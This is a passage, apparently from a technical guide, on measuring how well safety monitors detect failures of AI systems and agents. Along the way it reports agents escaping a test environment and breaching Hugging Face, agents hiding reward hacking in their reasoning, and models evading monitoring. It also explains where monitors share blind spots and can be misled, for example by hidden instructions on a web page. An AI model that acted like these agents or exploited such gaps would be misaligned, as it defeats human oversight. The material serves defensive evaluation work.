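To estimate a detection rate, the evaluator injects many failures and counts the alarms. If the monitor detects 45 out of 50, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. That is nearly as precise as the audit of 100,000 responses. If the monitor detects all 50, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 6%, again by the rule of three.

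This precise estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to detect as the injected ones, and it depends heavily on which failures the evaluator injects. Suppose a monitor detects every obvious failure and half of the subtle ones. Its detection rate is 90% if the test has 40 obvious and 10 subtle failures, but 60% if it has 10 obvious and 40 subtle ones. An evaluator should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of failure, and combine the rates only by weighting them by an estimate of how common each kind is in operation.

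Injected failures can also be easier to detect than real ones. If an evaluator inserts a false sentence into a correct answer, the sentence may differ in style from the text around it. A monitor might then detect the change of style but miss the same false claim when the model makes it in a consistent style. Asking the model to write the whole faulty answer avoids that problem, although a model told to be wrong may still write differently from one that makes a mistake.

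Testers can only inject kinds of failure that they have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of whole agent runs. The new evaluations should detect similar failures, but they provide no estimate of how many other kinds remain unknown.

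Replaying a recorded incident makes the test more realistic. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI replayed the agents' behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its strengthened monitoring system. The system alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The new monitors can therefore detect that behaviour, but OpenAI strengthened them after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. Even if the replay were a fair test, one detection in one attempt is compatible with almost any detection rate above 2.5%.

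OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and on synthetic transcripts, which are artificial records of agent runs, but it has not published the detection rates. NDTV Profit mentions a real case in September 2026, in which a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A real detection is better evidence than a replay of whether the monitor works in practice, but it gives no information about the failures the monitor missed.

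### Counting what two monitors catch

An operator can estimate missed failures by using two monitors and a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. The two monitors take the place of the two catches.

Suppose one monitor catches 90 failures in a day and another catches 60, and that 54 failures appear on both lists. The first monitor has caught 54 of the second monitor's 60 failures, or 90%. If those 60 are a fair sample of all failures, the first monitor has also caught 90% of the total, which must then be 100. In general,

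estimated total = (caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both,

and here 90 × 60 / 54 = 100. The two monitors together caught 90 + 60 − 54 = 96 different failures, so they both missed an estimated four. The operator gets this figure without auditing a single unflagged response.

The formula assumes that the monitors are independent, meaning that the second monitor is no more likely to catch a failure the first caught than one the first missed. In practice, some failures are easier for any monitor to catch, so the two lists overlap more than the formula assumes. The table shows the effect of changing only the overlap when there are actually 100 failures.

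| Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Really missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 108 | 8 | 0 |
| 54 | 96 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 58 | 92 | 93 | 1 | 8 |

With 58 failures in common, the operator would estimate that one failure had escaped both monitors, when eight had. The first monitor's detection rate would appear to be 97% instead of 90%. When the monitors share more blind spots, more failures escape both, but the estimate of missed failures gets lower. If the monitors tend to catch different failures, the estimate is too high, as in the first row, where the operator would search for eight failures that do not exist.

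Failures that neither monitor can detect do not affect the estimate. If the service had another 20 of these a day, the two lists would not change and the estimated total would still be 100. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a likely minimum, unless there is reason to think the monitors specialise in different failures.

Choosing monitors that use different signals reduces the problem. For an agent, one monitor could read the model's internal activity while another checks whether the promised file exists at the end of the run. Two language models that read the same transcript with the same instructions are a poor choice, because a misleading transcript can deceive both. The operator can test for shared blind spots by injecting failures and comparing the overlap with what independence predicts. If the monitors detect 90% and 60% of 100 injected failures, they should have about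 54 in common, give or take four or five. (Here the number of failures each one detects also varies by chance.)

The lists must contain only confirmed failures. If five false alarms from the first monitor stayed on its list, the estimated total would rise from 100 to nearly 106. The operator also has to decide whether two alarms are about the same failure, which is easy for single responses but harder for an agent run where several things went wrong.

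### Comparing a monitor with people's reports

Users notice some of a system's failures, and the operator can check whether the monitor had already flagged the cases they report. If it had flagged 18 of 20 confirmed reports, its detection rate on reported failures is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. This is capture-recapture with users as the second monitor, so it also requires that users and the monitor detect failures independently. Users must report without having seen the monitor's alarms, and the alarms must not depend on user reports.

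OpenAI made such a comparison for the coding agents its own staff use. In March 2026 it said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It sent more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI, the monitor had flagged every case that employees independently reported, and some that nobody had reported.

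The additional cases show that the monitor was more useful than relying on employees. Its perfect agreement with their reports is weaker evidence. If there were 10 reports, a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would have a 6% chance of flagging all 10. If there were 30, flagging all of them would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 10%, but only for the kinds of failure employees report.

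The main objection to the comparison is that employees report only what they happen to notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. A failure that is obvious to a busy programmer is probably obvious to a monitor that reads the whole transcript. The comparison leaves out failures that look normal to both, which matter most for the miss rate. It also contains few cases in which an agent tried to avoid detection, unless employees happened to notice them. To test the monitor on such cases, people have to construct them. OpenAI worded its statement accurately when it said that it had not detected any sabotage by its agents, because it did not claim that there had been none.

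Coverage sets another limit, since a monitor cannot detect a failure in traffic that it does not read. With f for the share of failures that occur in monitored traffic,

overall detection rate = f × detection rate in monitored traffic.

The share of traffic can be a poor substitute for f. The 0.1% of traffic that OpenAI did not monitor came mostly from unusual or local setups. If failures were 100 times as common there as elsewhere, that 0.1% would contain about 9% of the failures.

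In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system was set up to check only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. This does not directly contradict the earlier 99.9%, because the two figures have different dates and cover different traffic. If failures were equally common in checked and unchecked traffic, a monitor that detects 90% of failures in the traffic it reads would catch 68% of all failures at 75% coverage and 85% at 94% coverage.

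The review time may also have changed. In its October account, OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for every kind of traffic, and that it has pages switched off for internal coding agents. A monitor can therefore flag a failure in those agents without anyone responding quickly.

For services with many outside users, how users respond to the model can reveal failures that nobody explicitly reports. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of failure from these responses. A user who writes "I asked you not to change that file" has identified a possible failure without filing a report. A monitor that reads only the model's output does not use these responses, so the two methods are less likely to miss the same failures. However, this method depends on users noticing failures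 and objecting to them. Many people liked GPT-4o's sycophantic answers, and the plausible false reports in Wu's system went unnoticed for weeks.

### Why an estimate expires

An estimated miss rate applies to one version of a monitor watching one version of a system. Changing the model can make the estimate wrong, even if the monitor is unchanged and the new model is better. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car.

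A neural network controller drove the car. A separate monitor measured distances with a simulated laser scanner and triggered emergency braking when it detected an imminent collision. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training. They tested each version with the same monitor on 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random variations.

In each test, the car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard. The first drive showed every crash the monitor would have to prevent, so the researchers did not have to estimate how many it missed.

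Coverage here means the number of crashes that the monitor prevented, divided by the number that happened without it. This is stricter than a detection rate, because an alarm that comes too late to prevent the crash does not count. The table compares the second and fifth versions of the controller.

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
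|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, the additional training reduced the controller's crashes by 42% when the monitor was off. But the controller had mostly learned to avoid situations that the monitor could have handled, and the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. With the monitor on, it crashed slightly more often than the controller without the additional training. With twice as many vehicles, the additional training reduced crashes by 26% with the monitor off and increased them by 18% with it on.

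An engineer who measured the coverage with the second version and assumed it still applied to the fifth would have expected 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the estimate would have been 39% too low. The engineer would not have noticed the change from the monitor's false alarms, because their rate in normal traffic only fell from 0.7% to 0.6%.

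Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even at its best, with the monitor on, their car crashed about once every eight kilometres. Training also does not always reduce coverage. Between the first and second versions of the controller, crashes in normal traffic fell by almost half while coverage stayed at 76%.

The same thing could happen on the assistant service. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of the model's 100 errors a day, and a new version of the model eliminates 60 of those 90 but none of the 10 that the monitor misses. The monitor now catches 30 of 40 errors, so its detection rate falls from 90% to 75%, although users still receive 10 undetected errors a day. If the new version also makes five errors a day of a new kind that the monitor misses, total errors still fall from 100 to 45, but undetected errors rise from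 10 to 15. An operator should therefore track the number of missed failures per 100,000 responses as well as the detection rate.

Changes to the monitor have similar effects. New exclusions lower its detection rate, and replacing the model it runs on can do the same. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two sister models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. It attributes part of the difference to the monitor's instructions, which it had optimised for Sol. An operator who moves a monitor to another model to save money can therefore lose detections even if the new model is just as capable.

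Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the monitor and the system together after every change to the learned component, though they admit this is much more work than testing them separately. Repeating an audit that often may be impossible. The audit of the assistant service took 100 days to find about 10 missed failures, while Anthropic made at least three changes that affected the quality of Claude Code in about six weeks in the spring of 2026. An operator can instead repeat the fault injection test for every new version, since it takes only a few dozen failures, and use the audit to check that the test's results are realistic. At least some of the injected failures should come from the new version, because replaying old transcripts only measures how well the monitor detects the old model's failures.

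A model may also behave differently when it is watched. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

Training can cause a similar change if the monitor's alarms affect the model's rewards. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. Alarms then become rarer but failures do not, and an operator could mistake the higher miss rate for a better model. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example and keeps the example in training, so that the model gains nothing by hiding what it did.

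## Comparing and combining monitors

An operator who has measured two monitors still has to decide which one to use, or whether to use both. Papers often rank monitors by AUROC (also written AUC), which summarizes a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds. An operator runs the monitor at only one threshold, so the monitor with the highest AUROC may not be the best choice.

### What a higher AUROC means

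AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case, with a tie counting as half.

Consider two invented monitors for the assistant service:

- Monitor A gives 40% of the faulty responses a higher score than any healthy response, but it cannot tell the other 60% from healthy ones. Its AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.
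- Monitor B gives half of the healthy responses a lower score than any faulty response, but it cannot tell the other half from faulty ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

At a false positive rate of 1%, monitor A detects about 41 of the day's 100 faulty responses and monitor B detects 2. Monitor B has a higher AUROC because it performs better at thresholds that would flag a large share of healthy traffic. It could still be useful for exempting half of the healthy traffic from review.

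### A high AUROC with late alarms

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight monitors on a program that had learned to land a spacecraft in a simple video game. The tests covered nine kinds of disturbance, such as sensor noise or a stuck engine control, with 20 runs of each. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the disturbance began at step 166. The table shows the averages for four of the monitors.

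| Monitor | AUROC | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM, which predicts the lander's next state and scores the error | 0.874 | 271.9 steps |
| Time-series features, such as recent averages and trends | 0.839 | 49.2 steps |
| Mahalanobis distance from the average healthy state | 0.649 | 108.9 steps |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 steps |

PEDM had the highest AUROC of all eight monitors and the longest delay. Its threshold was the highest score it had given any healthy step in a validation set. Most disturbed steps scored above comparable healthy steps but below that maximum. Misses also lengthen the average delay, because a run without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the time left after the disturbance. For a disturbance that affected only the main engine, PEDM's average delay was exactly 334 steps, so it practically never raised an alarm.

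These figures do not prove that the time-series monitor is better. Most of the other monitors used a high percentile of healthy scores as their threshold, which is less strict than PEDM's rule, so the delays were not compared at equal numbers of false alarms. CUSUM was the fastest of the eight on the main-engine disturbance, but its AUROC was 0.470, which means it ranked disturbed steps no higher than healthy ones. It was probably fast only because it raised alarms often.

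The AUROC also depends on which healthy cases the evaluator chooses. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.901 when the evaluation compared steps after the disturbance with earlier steps. But its scores rose towards the end of every run, and its AUROC reached 0.812 even on runs without a disturbance. When Mittag and colleagues compared disturbed steps with healthy steps from the same point in the run, its AUROC fell to 0.539. An agent monitor's AUROC could be inflated in the same way if the monitor's score rises with the length of a run and failing runs are longer.

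### Fairer comparisons

A fair comparison of monitors holds the operator's tightest constraint constant. If the operator can tolerate few false alarms, the evaluator sets each monitor's threshold on the same healthy data to give them all the same false positive rate, then compares detection rates. If time is the tightest constraint, the evaluator compares the share of failures each monitor detects by a fixed deadline, again at the same false positive rate.

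Such a comparison can distinguish results that have similar AUROCs. Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* applied the same monitor to two collections of agent runs from other researchers. On ATBench, its AUROC was 0.779 and it detected 31% of unsafe runs. On AFTraj-2K, its AUROC was almost as high, at 0.745, but with false alarms allowed on 5% of healthy runs, it detected only 4.8% of failures. Flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught about as many. Most failures in AFTraj-2K ended within three steps of their onset, which gave the monitor little time to accumulate evidence.

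When people review every alarm, their time limits how many cases can be flagged, so monitors should be compared with each flagging the same number. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* did this for false success in agents. Its lightweight detector feeds counts of words and word pairs into a set of decision trees. The strongest competitor was a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read each run and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The judge did best when it could not see the agent's closing message.

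| Share of runs flagged | Detector: false successes found | Detector: precision | Judge: false successes found | Judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

At a 10% flag rate, the judge appears to find far fewer false successes than the detector, but with higher precision. That would be impossible if both had flagged the same number of runs from the same test set. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect monitor that flagged 10% of the runs in the judge's set could have found only 22% of the false successes.

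If the judge's result is converted to the detector's base rate, the judge would find about 16% of false successes with a precision of about 11%. The detector would still find more than four times as many false successes for the same review effort.

The judges did badly because they rated confident language highly. They scored runs in which the agent admitted failure below runs in which it wrongly claimed success, so their AUROC for distinguishing the two was between 0.18 and 0.30, far below chance. The detector depends on the vocabulary of its training data, so its AUROC fell from 0.83 to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. A simpler version recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 additional examples of each kind from the new domain.

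### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

All these comparisons treat every failure as equally bad. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take the consequences into account. They give every situation a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures how well the system does its job. Averaged over all cases,

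safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it

residual hazard = S with a perfect model − S with the monitor

availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it.

In the simplest version, every undetected error costs one unit of safety and every false alarm costs one unit of mission. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the measures become

safety gain = b × d, residual hazard = b × (1 − d), availability cost = (1 − b) × f.

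For the monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the simple version gives the same 90 detections, 10 misses and 999 false alarms per 100,000 responses already found for the assistant service.

The measures become useful when errors differ in severity. Suppose that 95 of the 100 daily errors are minor and cause one unit of harm each, while five are serious and cause 100 units each. The two monitors below have the same false positive rate.

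| | Monitor C | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors detected | 90 of 95 | 45 of 95 |
| Serious errors detected | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| Safety gain | 90 | 545 |
| Residual hazard | 505 | 50 |

Monitor D detects far fewer errors but leaves a tenth of the hazard. This result depends on the chosen weights, and Guérin and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method requires the evaluator to state them.

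Their experiment with a simulated car shows how much this choice can matter. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers disturbed the camera image in various ways over 53 runs. When they counted image-recognition errors, the monitor caught 76% of them, and its availability cost was only 0.065. When they instead counted accidents and the time the car spent driving, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents, and its availability cost rose to 0.800.

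The availability cost rose because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one false alarm on an early frame prevented nearly the whole trip. A car that could drive on after a few seconds would lose much less of the trip, so the figure of 0.800 depends as much on how the car responds to an alarm as on the monitor.

A false alarm can also make a system less safe. In another experiment, a drone that had lost its position looked for a place to land, and the monitor rejected places that seemed dangerous. If the monitor rejected all of them, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each proposed landing place separately, but only about a third when they scored where the drone would finally land. A monitor that blocks a correct answer about a medical emergency may likewise do more harm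 than one that lets a minor mistake through.

### How point adjustment flatters random alarms

Some benchmarks use a scoring rule that gives high marks to monitors with no skill at all. Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as measurements from a machine, usually label a whole stretch of time steps as anomalous. A monitor may raise an alarm at only one of those steps, which is often enough to alert an engineer. Under point adjustment, one alarm anywhere in the stretch counts as a detection of every step in it. In an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raises a method's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85. (The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).)

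The rule favours random alarms because it multiplies correct alarms but not false ones. Take a series of 10,000 steps with two anomalies of 500 steps each, and a monitor that flags 1% of steps at random. On average it raises 10 alarms during the anomalies and 90 outside them, so its precision is 10%, its recall is 1% and its F1 score is about 0.02. The chance that at least one alarm falls within a given anomaly is

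1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%.

After point adjustment, the monitor gets credit for about 993 anomalous steps and still has 90 false alarms. Its precision is now 92% and its F1 score about 0.95.

Real benchmarks show the same effect. *When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?* (2026) included random scores as a control on three datasets. The table lists F1 scores at the best possible threshold.

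| Method | MSL, adjusted | SMAP, adjusted | PSM, adjusted | MSL, not adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.874 | 0.842 | 0.981 | 0.199 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.907 | 0.385 |
| Isolation forest | 0.833 | 0.730 | 0.909 | 0.273 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.892 | 0.824 | 0.894 | 0.323 |

Random scores beat all three methods on two of the datasets with point adjustment, but come last on MSL without it. MSL is the only dataset with unadjusted scores in the table.

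Researchers have proposed several replacements. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a variant that counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within the anomaly's first k steps. Another variant requires the monitor to flag a minimum share of the anomaly. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores can still do well under the newer measures. A single random attempt rarely came close to the best real method. But on affiliation-F1, a popular measure, the best of three random attempts scored within 10% of the best real method on a quarter of the series. Measures based on precision and recall were much harder to inflate. Developers who publish a result should therefore report how many versions they tried.

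An evaluation of agent monitors can have the same flaw if it counts any alarm during a long failing run as a detection. Comparing the monitor with random alarms, as in the test of early warnings of repetition, is a simple safeguard.

### Monitors, checks and judges on the same agents

Dubey compared several ways of detecting agent failures on 2,823 recorded agent runs. The agents ran on small Qwen and Llama models or on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main monitor learns only from healthy runs. At each step it predicts what the next step should look like, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adds up the errors with CUSUM (cumulative sum). This takes less than a millisecond per step.

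The monitor did not transfer from Qwen to Llama without recalibration, which raised its AUROC on Llama runs from 0.527 to 0.885. Its detection rate also varied with the kind of failure. Across sets of runs, it detected 48% to 100% of injected loops, but at most 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document.

Most of the failures were injected, and the results on naturally occurring ones were weak. Dubey produced the natural failures by running 30 tasks at a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. Eleven runs failed. The agent stopped without answering in seven, invented a number in three, and mixed up its sources in one. The monitor caught one of the three invented numbers, and it ranked the failing runs no higher than the healthy ones. Even with a baseline recorded at the same temperature, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A five-line program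 that checked whether the last step contained an answer caught all seven runs that had stopped, with no false alarms.

Dubey also wrote deterministic checks, which are ordinary programs that always give the same result for the same run. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the data its tools returned. Another tests whether the agent made every tool call the task requires. The table compares these checks with the monitor on the same runs.

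| Method | Failures detected | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Check of the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Checks of the total and the required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

The checks had an advantage in this test because their author wrote them after inspecting failures from the same runs. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the check of the total caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. The check of the total alone therefore may not detect more failures than the monitor, but it causes far fewer false alarms. It raised none in 127 healthy runs, which puts the upper bound on its false positive rate at about 2.4%.

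These checks also worked on Llama without recalibration and caught all 110 failures. That test had only 10 healthy runs, too few to establish a low false positive rate. The main limitation of the checks is that somebody has to know in advance what a correct run must contain. That is possible for adding up prices but not for most questions people ask an assistant. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible price, the check still passes because the total is consistent with that price.

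Dubey tested a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It detected 55% of failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%), with a false positive rate of 5%. An earlier calculation in the paper had assumed a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the data the agent received had become corrupted. The monitor caught all of the corrupted-data cases in the same set of runs.

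When a check flagged a run in the study, the software returned the agent to an earlier step and told it which check had failed. This recovered 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent tried again without a hint. The share of successful tasks rose from 52% to 73%. The checks flagged no correct runs, so none were spoiled.

These results all come from one author and cover mostly small models and a narrow set of tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about how many runs used real tools, giving 770 in one passage and all 2,823 in another. A planned follow-up on invented numbers produced only two hallucinations in 55 runs, fewer than the required ten, so Dubey makes no claim about how well the monitor detects them.

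### Two monitors together

If two monitors miss different failures, an operator may want to run both. Suppose two monitors for the assistant service each miss 10% of faulty responses and have a false positive rate of 1%. The table assumes their false alarms are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Missed failures a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10 | 999 |
| Either monitor, independent misses | 1 | 1,988 |
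| Either monitor, identical misses | 10 | 1,988 |
| Both monitors, independent misses | 19 | 10 |

If the misses are independent, the probability that both monitors miss a failure is 10% × 10% = 1%. In general it is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

The probability that the second monitor misses a failure the first has missed can be as high as 100%. If neither monitor can recognise 8% of failures, the pair misses at least 8%, however well they complement each other on the rest. Raising an alarm when either monitor does still nearly doubles the false alarms.

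Even with independent misses, adding the second monitor catches nine more failures a day but raises 989 more false alarms, or about 110 for each additional failure. The first monitor alone raises 11 for each failure it detects. Before adding a second monitor, the operator should lower the first one's threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the pair, 1,988 a day, and see how many more failures it detects. An operator who can tolerate more misses could instead require both monitors to agree, which detects 81% of failures with only 10 false alarms a day.

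Dubey's data show that real monitors can be far from independent. On 1,002 runs with injected failures, the main monitor missed 357 and a simpler one, based on the distance from an average healthy step, missed 573. If their misses had been independent, the two monitors would have had about 204 in common, but they had 300. Capture-recapture would have estimated only 42 shared misses.

Combining the two scores into one did not solve this. The combined monitor had the best average AUROC, at 0.826, compared with 0.802 and 0.807 for the separate monitors. But its detection rate did not exceed the better single monitor's on any of the eight datasets, and was 14 percentage points lower on average. It is a reasonable choice only for an operator who does not know in advance which single monitor suits the system.

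A combination of monitors can miss too many errors to be useful even if each monitor's misses are independent of the others'. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for the model that finds a runway in camera images. One checked the aircraft's position and angle, one checked properties of the image such as brightness, and one checked the model's internal activity. The monitors missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the model's errors separately and 52% together, close to the 49% expected if their misses were independent.

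However, the three monitors together flagged 41% of all images to catch 48% of the errors. Flagging 41% of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The monitor that read the model's internal activity was much more selective, catching 20% of errors while flagging 11% of images. The other two added detections mainly because they raised many more alarms, and even random alarms would catch some errors that other monitors miss. Some of these alarms may still be justified, for example if the image shows dense fog.

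### When the monitor is itself a model

A monitor that depends on the model it monitors can fail along with it. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, the runway model's error rate rose from 20% to 82%. The monitor that read the model's internal activity caught only 6% of the errors, down from 20%, because the noise had disturbed the signals it relied on. The monitor that checked image properties flagged every noisy image.

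A language model that judges another model's output may make the same mistakes as that model, especially if both are versions of one model, as they may be when a company monitors its own agents. If both have learned the same false fact from similar training data, the judge will probably accept the answer. A web page with hidden instructions that mislead the agent may also mislead a judge that reads the page. Asking the judge five times and taking the majority answer removes some random mistakes, but not those the judge makes every time.

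Choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judges from four developers, and none had an AUROC above 0.65 for detecting false success. Adding the best judge's score to the detector's raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855. None of these tests measured whether a judge does worse on models related to it. An evaluator could test this by giving the judge similar failures from its own model family and from an unrelated one, then comparing the detection rates.

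As with capture-recapture, combining monitors works better when they use different evidence, such as a judge that reads the transcript and a program that checks the database for the promised refund. In the false-success study, false claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures on airline and retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. Only one domain had this check, so the difference may have another cause.

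### What a reliability claim should state

The checklist below covers what a reader needs to compare one published claim with another, or to judge whether a claim applies to their own system. The examples are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure, and who decides | A response with a false factual claim, confirmed by two reviewers |
| Which system the monitor watched, when, and how much of its traffic | Version 4 of the assistant in September; 97% of responses |
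| The monitor's version, instructions and threshold | Version 2, with the published instructions and a threshold of 0.8 |
| Where the test failures came from | 50 injected failures of five kinds, which the monitor's developer had not seen |
| The detection rate for each kind of failure, with counts | 45 of 50 overall (95% confidence interval 78% to 97%); only 5 of 10 invented quotations |
| The false positive rate, with counts | 20 of 2,000 healthy responses, or 1% (0.6% to 1.5%) |
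| False alarms per day, and precision at the live base rate | About 1,000 a day; 8% of alarms are real if 0.1% of responses are faulty |
| The share of all failures detected by a deadline | 40 of 50 before the user received the response |
| A comparison at equal false alarms or equal review effort | The previous monitor detected 35 of the same 50; random alarms would detect at most one or two |
| What the monitor shares with the system and with other monitors | The same base model as the assistant; a second monitor missed four of the same five failures |
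| How many designs the developer tried, and who ran the test | The best of three designs, chosen on separate data; the seller ran the test |
| What happens after an alarm, and what a false alarm costs | The service writes the response again, which takes four seconds |
| Which changes require a new test | Any change to the model, the monitor or their instructions |
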